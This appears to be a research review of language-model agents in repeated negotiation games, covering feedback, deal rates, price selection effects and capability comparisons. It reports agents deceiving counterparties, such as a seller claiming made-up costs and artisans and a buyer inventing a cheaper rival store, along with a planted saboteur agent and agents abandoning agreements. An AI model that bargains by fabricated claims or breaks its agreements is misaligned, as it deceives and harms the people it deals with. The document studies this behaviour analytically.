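# Language model agents in repeated negotiation and games: what accumulated history improves and how it leads to deadlock

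## How repeated play works for a language model agent, and how it fails

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, takes actions as well as writing text. It can make or accept an offer, cast a vote or buy something. Firms already use such agents in some contract talks and supplier negotiations (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, 2026). Researchers mostly study them in small artificial games, because a game has fixed rules and ends in a payoff that anyone can check.

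In many of these games, the agent repeatedly faces the same task, and often the same partner, and can see a record of the earlier meetings. A person in that position would usually improve and learn whom to deal with. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models also improve. In a price-haggling game, stronger models got better prices over time but ran a higher risk of ending with no deal.

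### The loop

A language model's output depends on its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its prompt, which is the text it receives before it answers. In experiments on repeated play, the weights normally stay the same throughout. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) also describes language models as "inherently stateless", meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless someone writes it into the next prompt. An agent can therefore carry information from one game to the next only as text in its prompt. A change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

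The procedure is much the same across experiments:

1. The agent receives the rules, its private information (the lowest price it may accept, say) and any record of earlier games. It plays until the game ends.
2. Ordinary software around the model stores what happened.
3. A formula, a second model or the agent's own model judges the result.
4. The software joins the record, the judgement and the rules into a new prompt, often with an instruction on how to use them.
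5. The agent plays again.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested a minimal version of this loop. Their prompt held the task and all earlier attempts that would fit, each followed by a number labelled "Reward". In one version, the instruction alternated between asking for something different from every earlier attempt and asking for the best answer the high-scoring attempts suggested. GPT-4.1 got better at the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and the gains shrank when the researchers shortened the record or removed the rewards. This is fairly direct evidence that the improvement came from the record. But a puzzle does not react to the player, so an answer that scored well remains right. In a negotiation, a price that one buyer accepted may drive off the next, and a partner with a record of its own may have changed its play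 in the meantime.

A turn is a single message, offer or proposal within a game. A round is one complete play that ends in payoffs, after which another may follow. The difference matters because an agent can adapt within a round, for instance by lowering its price after a refusal, without any memory of earlier rounds. Published work does not use these terms consistently. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) allows ten "rounds" per negotiation, which are turns by this definition. So are the "rounds" of Sarker and colleagues, each of which consists of a proposal and a vote. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) does distinguish the two. Its agents play four rounds, and in each they send up to five messages apiece before making a decision that either pays off or does not.

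### What the agent sees of the past

The most complete form of history is a full transcript. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the prompt contains every earlier round word for word, plus the unfinished current one. The prompt therefore grows with each round, and models get worse at picking out what matters as it nears their maximum length.

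*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents a shorter record, a list of all players' past decisions limited to a set number of recent rounds. It runs the same games with nine memory settings, from no history to the last 80 rounds. An experimenter or company therefore chooses how long an agent's memory is, and two studies of the same game can use different lengths without either being wrong.

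Goodyear and colleagues compared several forms of history in a game where agents repeatedly choose a road through a small network, and a road's payoff falls as more agents choose it. They tested eight combinations, varying whether the history was a full chat transcript or a summary table, whether it covered everyone's moves or only the agent's own, and whether it showed payoff or regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what its best available choice would have earned. Summaries, regret and less information about other players each led to steadier play, closer to the equilibrium, where no agent gains by switching roads alone. A longer record was therefore not better in this game. However, the result comes from a single game with a simple equilibrium, where steady play is desirable, as it would not be in a negotiation stuck on a bad split.

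The most compressed history is a score. Sarker and colleagues let no transcript pass from one round to the next. Each agent carries only a number between 0 and 1 for every other party, its trust in that party, which starts at 0.5. In two of their three methods the agent rates each party's conduct after the round and updates as follows:

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × latest rating

A party's trust score drops from 0.5 to 0.41 if it receives a rating of 0.2 in the first round, and to about 0.35 after a second such rating. In the third method, the agent only counts good and bad acts, and a fixed statistical rule converts the counts into a trust score. Either way, the score reflects who obstructed but not what they objected to. This omission matters less in this experiment because the project under negotiation changes every round.

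Experiments also differ in which agents have a record of earlier play. Fu and colleagues give one only to the player they want to improve, and its rival starts afresh each time. Liu and colleagues show every player the same record. Yao and colleagues test both arrangements, letting both agents keep their history in one and wiping one agent's context after every round in the other. When only one agent has a record, a change in the results is easy to trace to that agent, but we learn little about how two agents behave when both remember. When both do, they adapt to each other, so a shift in price or cooperation over time is the result of both agents' behavior.

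### What the agent learns about how it did

The simplest feedback is the payoff, such as the $17 a seller received. Regret also includes what a better choice would have earned, so the agent can see which way to adjust. Written advice gives even more guidance. Fu and colleagues use a second copy of the player's model as a critic. It reads the dialogue and writes three suggestions for getting a better price next time.

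Song and colleagues argue for giving the agent numerical feedback alone instead of verbal self-criticism. A model's advice is only as good as its knowledge of the task, and any faults it invents accumulate when each revision builds on the last. Numerical feedback avoids these misdiagnoses, but the agent must then work out what to change. This is hard in a negotiation because a single final price results from a dozen messages by two parties.

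A utility score sits between the two, since it weighs several goals in one figure. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, score a buyer by

score = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Consumer surplus is the buyer's share of the range between the most it would pay and the seller's cost. Negotiation power measures how far the price fell from the seller's opening demand towards that cost. The acquisition ratio measures how close in meaning the buyer's purchase was to what it wanted. The researchers fitted the weights of these three terms to the choices of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. The combined score predicted those choices better than profit alone did (0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Consumer surplus and negotiation power still rise as the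 price falls, and both depend on the seller's cost, which a real buyer seldom knows. A buyer that saw its consumer surplus as a separate figure could calculate the seller's cost from it, so this kind of feedback can give the buyer information about the seller as well as an assessment of its own performance.

### Price against deal rate

Three quantities are enough to judge whether an agent has improved. The fallback value is what a party receives if there is no agreement; negotiation textbooks call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", and economists speak of a reservation value. Surplus is what the party gains from an agreement above that fallback. The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. For a seller,

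expected surplus = deal rate × (price − fallback value)

where the price is the average over the rounds that closed. A round without a deal adds nothing, because the seller simply keeps its fallback. For a buyer the bracket becomes the most it would pay minus the price.

Suppose a seller could get $10 for an item elsewhere and sells it for $17 in 95% of its games. Its expected surplus is 0.95 × $7 = $6.65 per game. After some feedback, it holds out for $18, so each sale now brings a surplus of $8. This raises its expected surplus only if the deal rate stays above 6.65 ÷ 8, or about 83%. At a 90% deal rate, the expected surplus rises to $7.20, but at 75% it falls to $6.00, even though the average selling price has gone up.

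The break-even point depends heavily on the fallback. If the same seller could get $16 elsewhere, raising its price from $17 to $18 would double its surplus per sale, and it would break even if it lost half its deals. Neither a lower deal rate nor a higher price is therefore enough to show whether bargaining got worse or better. Price is a particularly weak measure when researchers average it over completed sales only.

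Bergemann and colleagues account for the trade-off in their ranking by multiplying the deal rate by the surplus share, so a missed deal counts as zero. The surplus share is the fraction of the total available gain that an agent captures. Sarker and colleagues also count a disagreement as zero surplus for the honest parties.

Expected surplus doesn't measure reliability, which is how consistently an agent gets an acceptable result. In the invented example, a seller at $18 with a deal rate of 83% earns on average about what it earned at $17, but it fails to make a deal 17 times in 100 instead of 5. Those extra failures matter to someone selling one house, though someone selling a thousand balloons can ignore them.

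### Four outcomes behind a failed negotiation

Sometimes the right outcome is no deal. If a seller needs at least $50 and the buyer can pay at most $40, any price leaves at least one of them worse off than walking away. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately included such cases in their test. Each pair of models negotiated over 600 listings, 200 of which offered no possible gain, so an agent that closed every deal would have been wrong on a third of the listings.

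Deadlock is a failure to agree or act when some outcome would have left every party better off, or every honest party if one is a saboteur. Bergemann and colleagues tested five models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3) on 400 listings where a deal could benefit both sides, and the models closed between 86% and 98% of them, depending on the model and its role. Agents reached agreement much less often in the five-party negotiations run by Sarker and colleagues, who planted one agent that secretly wanted no agreement. They made sure there was always a deal that the other four could accept and pass without the saboteur's vote. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast that had trust scores but no guidance on using them still failed to agree in 47.0% to 64.5% of rounds.

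Only an observer who knows everyone's private values can tell deadlock from a correct refusal. The parties lack that information, so some deadlock may be unavoidable. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both sides' values are private, no trading procedure can in general secure every worthwhile deal if it must also leave each side free to refuse, give neither a reason to misstate its value, and work without an outside subsidy. Holding out for a high price can be a good choice for a seller even though it loses the buyers who can't pay that much.

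An agent can also accept a deal worse than its fallback. Such deals raise the agreement rate, so they can look like success. In the baseline runs of Sarker and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini without step-by-step reasoning reached agreement in 99.5% of rounds, but 67.8% of those agreements left a party with less than its fallback. With reasoning, the figures were 95.5% and 14.7%. Bergemann and colleagues found that the error was rare on average but depended on the opponent. When GPT-4.1 was the seller and had nothing to gain from a deal, it accepted a losing price 2.3% of the time overall and 11.5% against o3. Weaker models seem more prone to this error. In a contract negotiation among the ten models of *GENSTRAT* (2026), some deals were worth less than the accepting party's walk-away value, and the five weaker models made all but one of them.

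The last failure is the broken agreement, in which the agents agree on something and one of them then does something else. This can only happen when talking and acting are separate steps. In the price negotiations of Bergemann and colleagues, accepting an offer completes the sale, so neither side can break the agreement afterwards. In the game of Yao and colleagues, two agents talk and then each submit a purchase from a common stock, and both get nothing if their purchases together exceed the stock. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash as players, a judging model found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds that overdrew the stock. These percentages are rough because the judge's labels matched human labels only moderately well.

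Fu and colleagues use "risk of breaking the deal" to mean the risk that the buyer and seller never reach a deal.

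## The 2023 price-haggling experiment with an AI critic

The idea for the experiment came from AlphaGo Zero, a program that became strong at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In May 2023, Fu and colleagues asked whether language models could similarly improve each other at haggling. If so, developers might build strong agents with little human labour, but the researchers point out that there would also be little human oversight.

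Their method, in-context learning from AI feedback, adds a critic, which AlphaGo Zero did not have. After each round the critic advises one of the players, and that player's next prompt contains its earlier dialogues and the advice. From the third round on, the prompt also shows how the player's first attempt to follow the advice turned out. The researchers preferred this to retraining the models because retraining is expensive and many people have no access to the weights.

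### The rules of the game

A seller and a buyer haggle over a balloon. The researchers wrote the opening lines. The seller always calls it a good balloon and asks for $20, and the buyer always asks to buy it for $10, so any deal between players who follow the rules falls between those two prices. The seller's only other instruction is to sell high, and the buyer's is to buy low. The seller has no cost to cover and the buyer has no budget, so neither has a defined fallback value.

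Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, acts as moderator. It reads the last four exchanges and decides whether the players are still negotiating, have a deal or have failed to reach one. This is hard because players can agree or walk away in many different words. The moderator recognised deals better than failures. The researchers added its mistakes to its prompt with the right labels until, by their own inspection, it was correct about 90% of the time.

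The critic reads all of its player's past dialogues and all the previous advice before writing its three suggestions. Many of the suggestions are standard bargaining tricks. One critic told a buyer to "flinch" at the seller's offer, and the buyer said that the price was higher than expected and made up another store that sold a similar balloon for $14. Another critic recommended silence, so the buyer typed the word "pause" before buying the balloon for $13. A seller who had learned to split the difference between $15 and $18 proposed $16.75, slightly above the midpoint of $16.50.

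The opponent is always GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no advice and no memory of earlier rounds.

Fu and colleagues tried six models as the player to be improved and dropped two early. Cohere's Command model could not tell good prices from bad ones. As a seller, it refused $10 and then offered to accept $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 could play the game but did not respond to the critic's advice, and it sold its balloon for $11 both before and after receiving it. The remaining four were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.0 and Claude 1.3.

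### Prices after one round of advice

The first experiment had two rounds, one before the advice and one after. The models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompts lead to different haggles, and the researchers repeated the game 500 times for each setting. They also tested human advice by writing ten suggestions and giving the seller three of them at random. The average selling prices were:

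| Seller | Before advice | After human suggestions | After the AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $16.26 | $16.83 | $17.03 |
| Claude Instant 1.0 | $14.74 | $16.33 | $15.98 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.89 | $16.98 |

The critic did about as well as human suggestions drawn at random from a list. That standard is easy to meet, since nobody had written those suggestions for the game the seller had just played, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may understate the value of human advice. The result also suggests that much of the gain came from general encouragement to bargain harder, because a random tip worked nearly as well as one from a critic that had read the dialogue.

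In one published example, a Claude Instant seller first sold the balloon for $16 after a short exchange of numbers. Its critic recommended stressing how rare the balloon was, building rapport and being ready to walk away. In the next round, the seller described high-quality latex and expert artisans, claimed that $15 would not cover its costs, and got $17. The buyer had called $16 the highest it could go in the first round, but it had no fixed budget and, by the second round, no memory of having said so.

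Buyers were harder to improve. After advice, the average price paid fell by only $0.2 and $0.5 for the two weaker models, compared with $1.2 for Claude 1.3 and $3.0 for GPT-4. The stronger models therefore gained more from the critic in this role, and the difference is large enough to take seriously. Smaller differences are less reliable, because the researchers' price histograms show gains of $1.0 and $1.7 for the two weaker sellers, while the table above shows $0.77 and $1.24.

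### What happened over five rounds

In the second experiment, the same player played five rounds and received new advice after each. The researchers repeated this sequence 200 times and published the prices and deal rates as curves, which show clear trends.

As sellers, all four models raised their price at least once. Claude Instant gained only from the first piece of advice, while GPT-3.5 Turbo kept improving. In the buyer role, Claude Instant did not improve, Claude 1.3 levelled off after three rounds, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 kept getting lower prices. Fu and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which models kept improving, since they also write that only GPT-4 could improve over all five rounds.

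For sellers, the share of games that ended in a deal fell continuously as their prices rose, and buyers who got better prices also left more often without a balloon. Chance probably doesn't explain a decline that continues over several rounds, but it could easily produce a small difference between two rounds, since the standard error is nearly three percentage points with 200 games and a deal rate of 80%.

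The moderator is another source of uncertainty. If it mislabels up to a tenth of the dialogues, the error may be as large as some of the changes in deal rate. A constant error rate would matter little when comparing rounds, but the rate may have risen or fallen as GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote longer and more elaborate replies over the rounds.

Claude 1.3 wrote more than GPT-4 but got worse prices and fewer deals, so the researchers also infer that GPT-4 used its extra words more strategically. This is plausible, but their examples of longer replies come from sellers, while the prices and deal rates they cite come from buyers. They also did not test whether longer replies caused better prices, for example by limiting the number of words.

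### Who ran the higher risk

As a buyer, GPT-4 paid less and closed more deals than either GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 1.3, and Fu and colleagues say it achieved the best trade-off. The results therefore don't support the claim that stronger models fail to agree more often than weaker ones, although the abstract could easily be read that way. In it, Fu and colleagues write that stronger agents can keep improving but "have a higher risk of breaking the deal".

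Comparing each model with itself in earlier rounds shows the higher risk most clearly. After four rounds of advice, a seller asked for more and lost more sales than it had at the start. The experiment is therefore evidence that this kind of repeated advice makes deals less likely, but it provides little evidence about whether capability does.

### The target rises every round

One likely reason is that the player tries to improve on its previous price in each new round. In the published example, the Claude Instant seller acknowledged the critic's advice and added that it would try to get more than the $16.0 of the previous round. Once it has sold for $17, it has to beat $17 in the next round. Fu and colleagues note that this makes continued improvement harder. It also means that a seller that gets $17 again has missed its target, even though $17 is a good price.

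The target only moves up, and the room above it shrinks because the seller's own opening price is $20. Nothing in the critic's task limits this rise. The critic has to suggest ways to get a more favourable price, and one of its suggestions in the example was to be willing to walk away.

Other researchers have used goals that penalize failure to reach a deal. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a seller trained on Craigslist listings, whose reward is the sale price divided by the listing price, or zero if there is no deal. For a balloon listed at $20, raising the sale price from $16 to $17 increases this reward from 0.80 to 0.85. Holding out for $17 therefore raises the expected reward only if the seller keeps at least 94% of the deals it would have made at $16, which encourages caution. A seller maximizing expected surplus would make the same tradeoff if the balloon were worth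 nothing to it unsold.

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also gives failed talks a zero, but on a different scale. The buyer scores 1 for a deal at its own target price and 0 for a deal at the seller's target. Paying the seller's full target therefore scores no better than walking away, and a buyer that optimises this score gains little by avoiding a breakdown when the seller won't lower its price. So a zero for failed deals is not enough to make an agent careful, because its behaviour also depends on how much credit it gets for a mediocre deal.

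Some evidence suggests that a critic's advice need not reduce the number of deals when the player isn't trying to beat its last price. *METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the critic method as a baseline in simulated Craigslist bargaining, with AI feedback helping the buyer choose its next move during the conversation. Compared with a plain prompt, the critic method raised the buyer's success rate from 18.5% to 32.5% and its price score from 0.154 to 0.231. Both also rose against human sellers. A method that searches ahead through possible conversations succeeded more often, in 49.5% of the simulated cases, but its price score was only 0.125. The task and set-up differ too much from the balloon game to prove that the rising target caused the lost sales there, but the results show that advice can improve price and success together.

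### The opponent cannot learn

The game is quite unlike repeated dealing between two parties because the opponent has no memory of previous games. The seller gets five attempts against an opponent that has no record that it paid $17 last time or that the story about the artisans was made up.

This probably makes the price gains look larger, since a buyer that remembered earlier rounds could recognise a repeated trick. The effect on the deal rate is less obvious. A buyer with memory might learn roughly where the seller will settle and stop making hopeless offers, which would save some deals. It might also bargain harder after a bad price, and some deals could then fail because both sides were trying to beat their last result. Fu and colleagues did not run a version in which both players remember, so the experiment does not show which effect is larger.

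It is also unclear how well the lessons apply to other negotiations. The researchers report that their results hold when they replace the balloon with other items, but they reran the whole process for each new product. Deng and colleagues consider the method impractical because it needs several rounds of simulated play for every new case. Sellers rarely get five practice rounds against a copy of the customer before each real sale.

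Some of the failures may also have a simpler cause. The sample command that Fu (2023) published with the *GPT-Bargaining* code sets "n_round" to 10. If this limits the number of exchanges in one game, as seems likely, players who concede more slowly would more often reach the limit without a deal, even if neither decided to leave.

### Lost deals can raise the average price

A failed negotiation has no price. Fu and colleagues do not say how they treated failed games when they calculated average prices, but the natural choice is to exclude them. If they did so, the average could rise even if no buyer paid more.

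Suppose a seller plays ten games, selling a balloon in each, twice at each of $14, $15, $16, $17 and $18. The average price is $16. If the seller now refuses anything below $16 but otherwise plays as before, it loses four sales and the remaining six average $17. On a chart of average prices, it appears to have learned to bargain. But if it could have got $10 for the balloon elsewhere, its expected surplus per game has fallen from $6.00 to $4.20 (0.6 × $7).

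This is a selection effect, because the average covers different sets of games before and after the advice. For lost sales alone to have raised Claude 1.3's average from $15.40 to $16.98, the seller would have had to lose at least 23% of its sales, even if all of those had been at the $10 minimum. If the lost sales had averaged a more realistic $12, the figure would be about 32%. That is a lot after a single round of advice, so at least part of Claude 1.3's gain was probably real. Lost sales could more easily explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's smaller gain, which would require losing only 11% of sales at the $10 minimum, or 15% at $12.

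The effect could be larger over five rounds, because the sellers' deal rates kept falling. The loss of low-priced sales may partly explain both the rising prices and the falling deal rates.

Whether the sellers ended up better off depends on their expected surplus, which can't be calculated without a fallback value for the balloon, and the game never specified one. If the fallback value is $10, Claude 1.3's surplus per sale rises from $5.40 to $6.98 after one round of advice, so it comes out ahead as long as it keeps 77% of its earlier deals. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have to keep 89%. If the fallback value is $14, Claude 1.3 could lose more than half of its deals and still come out ahead.

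### Feedback that counts the deal itself

Oh and colleagues gave the seller a cost and the buyer a budget. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine products, from a soccer ball to a drone, and nine markets. The simplest market has one product and no complications. The other eight let the parties mislead each other, and some add a monopoly seller, payment in instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. Four of the eight also let the buyer switch to a similar product. The seller's opening price is always above the buyer's budget, so the buyer can't accept it.

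Unlike the critic's feedback, theirs is a formula in the buyer's prompt. It defines the MERIT score, the weighted sum of consumer surplus, negotiation power and acquisition ratio described earlier. The buyer has to maximise this score during a single negotiation and carries nothing over to the next. It does not know the seller's cost, so the prompt tells it to guess as low as is realistic.

In one example, the buyer has a budget of $500 for a camera that the seller first offered at $550. The buyer thinks the camera cost the seller $400, so a price of $450 is worth 2.20 points out of 3. When it considers a cost of $350 instead, the same price is worth only 1.88, because the seller would be keeping more of the available gain. A lower guess gives the buyer a reason to keep bargaining for a lower price.

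The prompt and the scoring formula both discourage the buyer from pushing for a lower price. The prompt tells it to avoid a failed deal, an instruction the balloon critic did not have. The formula gives 1.10 points for getting the desired product at any price, which makes the buyer more cautious than profit alone would. If the buyer in the example, with a guess of $400, can push the price from $450 down to $430, its score rises from 2.20 to 2.52, so pushing is worthwhile only if at least 87% of its deals still close. If only money counted, the saving would rise from $50 to $70, and pushing would be worthwhile if just 71% closed.

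#### Effects on deal rates

The researchers compared the formula with two other prompts. One contains only an instruction for the buyer to reason before each action. In the other, OG-Narrator, a fixed rule raises the buyer's offers linearly from half the budget to the full budget, and the model only puts them into words. Each pair of models negotiated ten times per product in each market, and a failed negotiation scored zero.

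The formula sharply raised deal rates for older models buying from a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller. With a single product on offer, GPT-4o mini's deal rate rose from 73.0% under the plain reasoning prompt to 97.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose from 63.2% to 99.8%. An earlier version of the work, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), reported smaller increases of 19.3% for GPT-4o and 14.4% each for GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

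The formula helped newer buyers less. Six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, bargained with a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. They closed 96.4% of single-product deals with the plain prompt and 96.6% with the formula. When they could choose among several products, the average deal rate rose from 92.0% to 96.1%, but almost all of that gain came from OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Much of the formula's effect on deal rates therefore came from correcting weak bargaining that most newer models no longer showed.

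The deal rate also depended on the type of market. For the five older models with the plain prompt, permission to deceive left the single-product deal rate almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.4% in the plainest market. Adding substitutes raised it to 89.2%, since a buyer that cannot agree on a deal for the camera it wants can still buy another one.

#### Effects on price and profit

A buyer that has the scoring formula in its prompt should get a higher score, so the MERIT results are partly built in. The money is a better test. Oh and colleagues published it for three of the newer buyers in the single-product markets. Prices cover completed deals only, while profit is the budget minus the price, averaged over all attempts with failures at zero:

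| Buyer | Prompt | Deal rate | Average price | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Plain reasoning | 99.6% | $278.6 | $22.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | OG-Narrator | 50.4% | $184.7 | $25.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | MERIT formula | 99.1% | $270.1 | $30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain reasoning | 100% | $286.7 | $14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OG-Narrator | 12.2% | $176.3 | $6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MERIT formula | 99.8% | $276.9 | $24.1 |
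| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain reasoning | 99.8% | $295.0 | $6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OG-Narrator | 67.1% | $218.0 | $40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MERIT formula | 99.8% | $281.5 | $19.6 |

All three buyers paid less with the formula than with the plain prompt, and their deal rates fell by at most half a percentage point. Prices had a lot of room to fall, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was spending nearly its whole budget with the plain prompt.

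The DeepSeek rows show that the average price of completed deals can be very misleading. OG-Narrator has by far the lowest average price, $110 below the plain prompt, but also the lowest profit, because seven in eight negotiations failed. Most of the $110 gap arose because the negotiations that succeeded were mostly about cheaper goods. A profit of $6.3 per attempt at a deal rate of 12.2% is about $52 per completed deal, so the average budget for the items it bought was about $228, compared with about $301 for all items. By this estimate, the cheaper goods account for roughly $73 of the gap and better terms for only $37. The 2023 experiment avoided this particular distortion because all its balloons had the same opening price.

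Claude Sonnet 4.5 made twice as much profit per attempt with OG-Narrator as with the formula, even though a third of its OG-Narrator negotiations ended without a deal. That is the best of its three results for a buyer who can easily go elsewhere, but a buyer who needs the item may accept less profit for the formula's 99.8% deal rate.

Oh and colleagues also examined why the formula worked. In ten dialogues with GPT-4o as the buyer, 21 of its 82 sentences of private reasoning with the formula concerned the seller's costs, profits or next move, compared with 1 of 48 under the plain prompt. They then dropped the formula and told the buyer to consider the seller's likely minimum price, its flexibility and its probable reaction to the next offer. GPT-4o's single-product score rose from 1.120 to 1.636, slightly above the 1.606 it reached with the formula. The formula's numbers may therefore matter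 less than thinking about what the other side can accept, which the balloon critic's advice on flinching and silence did little to encourage.

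## Whether stronger models win more and close fewer deals

As a buyer in the balloon game, GPT-4 paid less and closed more deals than two weaker models. This result covers only one model in one role, so it does not settle whether stronger models generally close fewer deals. Researchers have since compared many more models in several kinds of bargaining.

The agents in these tests have no record of earlier negotiations, so they can adapt only within the current one. The results therefore show how well a model bargains without that history. They don't show whether a stronger model learns more from experience. The tests are still relevant because they identify bargaining habits that lose deals, and feedback can encourage those habits.

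Researchers also define "stronger" in different ways. Some compare large models with small ones, others compare a company's best model with its cheaper or older ones, and others use a public ranking.

### Larger gains, less evenly shared

Zhang, Chen and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, running more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. In one game the agents divide a set of items, in another they bargain over a treaty, and in the third they jointly choose projects to fund from a shared budget. The researchers also varied the number of agents, up to ten, and how strongly the agents' interests conflicted.

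The researchers measured capability partly by LMArena Elo, a chess-style rating based on people's votes between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The rating reflects what people like in a chatbot, so it need not predict success in bargaining. The researchers also varied the reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may produce while working out its next move.

More capable agents jointly captured more of the available gain, and they also took more from weaker agents. Both can happen because the total is not fixed. For example, two weak agents might overlook a good trade and get 40 points each out of a possible total of 100. If a stronger agent replaces one of them and finds the trade, the total might rise to 95, with 60 going to the stronger agent and 35 to the weaker one, five fewer than before. Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that nobody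 ends up worse off.

To judge whether a share is excessive, a Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses two standards of fairness. For the item and treaty games, it uses the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' surpluses. For the budget game, it uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays for a project according to how much it values it. By these standards, the signs of exploitation were strongest in the item and treaty games. In the budget game, the larger problem was that agents failed to coordinate when money was scarce.

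The rise in joint gains is evidence that stronger models don't deadlock more. A failed negotiation produces no gain, so a pair that captures 95% of what is available can't be losing a tenth of it to breakdowns. Negotiations with sharply conflicting interests may be an exception. Another version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that the effect of capability becomes non-monotone at high competition, so a more capable model sometimes does worse than a less capable one. Deadlock is a plausible reason, since agents with little to gain from each other have little reason to compromise, but poor agreements could produce the same pattern.

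Stronger models also did better in studies of ordinary haggling. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer markets and found that models with more parameters got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, with GPT-3.5 the weakest in both roles. The choice of seller model affected the outcome much more than the choice of buyer model. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from a business school's negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken a semester of instruction.

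### A supply contract with a calculable best outcome

A negotiation is hard to judge without knowing what ideal players would have done, so Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, chose a game for which economists had worked this out. A manufacturer and a retailer negotiate how many units the retailer will order and how much it will pay in total. Each unit costs the manufacturer $30 to make, and the retailer sells it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40.

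If demand is high and the retailer orders 80 units, it can expect to sell about 76, because demand sometimes falls below 80 and the retailer can't sell more than 80 when demand is higher. Its expected revenue is therefore about $4,560, while production costs $2,400. That leaves about $2,160 to divide, and any payment between $2,400 and about $4,560 makes both sides better off than no deal.

Each side in this game has a discount factor, a number that reduces the value of a deal with every turn that passes, and both agents know both factors. At 0.9, a deal on the third turn is worth 81% of the same deal on the first turn, and at 0.4 it is worth 16%.

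The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player chooses the best reply to the other's strategy given its beliefs about hidden information, and updates those beliefs from the offers it sees. In this equilibrium, a retailer that moves first makes an offer that reveals its demand, and the manufacturer accepts. If the manufacturer moves first, a high-demand retailer accepts at once, and a low-demand retailer makes a counteroffer that the manufacturer accepts. Players who follow the equilibrium therefore need 1.25 turns on average.

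Liang and Xu had nine models play against copies of themselves, with 240 negotiations per model and a limit of ten turns. They grouped the models into three tiers:

| Tier | Models | Agreements | Average turns | Share of possible gain | Share after the cost of delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
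| Mid-tier | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The flagship models took longer to agree but always reached a deal. The baseline models account for 23 of the 24 negotiations that ended without a deal.

The gap in reliability between the baseline models and the other two tiers was much larger than the agreement rates suggest. Many of the baseline models' agreements left one side with an expected loss, although both agents were prompted to reject such contracts. If these agreements count as failures, the baseline models reached an acceptable result in only about 78% of negotiations, compared with over 99% for the other two tiers.

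Most of the loss-making contracts came from two models. GPT-4o mini accepted or offered one in 36.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only models in the study that don't reason before they answer, but they are also the oldest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements. In about four-fifths of the bad contracts, the retailer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. This mistake is easy to make because a retailer that multiplied 80 units by $60 would get $4,800 and might accept a price of $4,600, which would lose it money.

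#### What the extra turns cost and earned

When gains are discounted for delay, the flagship models lose their advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that needed only 2.45 turns, had the best discounted result, at 79.3% of the possible gain. Qwen3-Max took 3.75 turns and had the worst, at 50.8%. However, the penalty for delay existed only as a number in the prompt, and a turn between two language models takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. The undiscounted figures are more relevant to a firm that can wait a minute.

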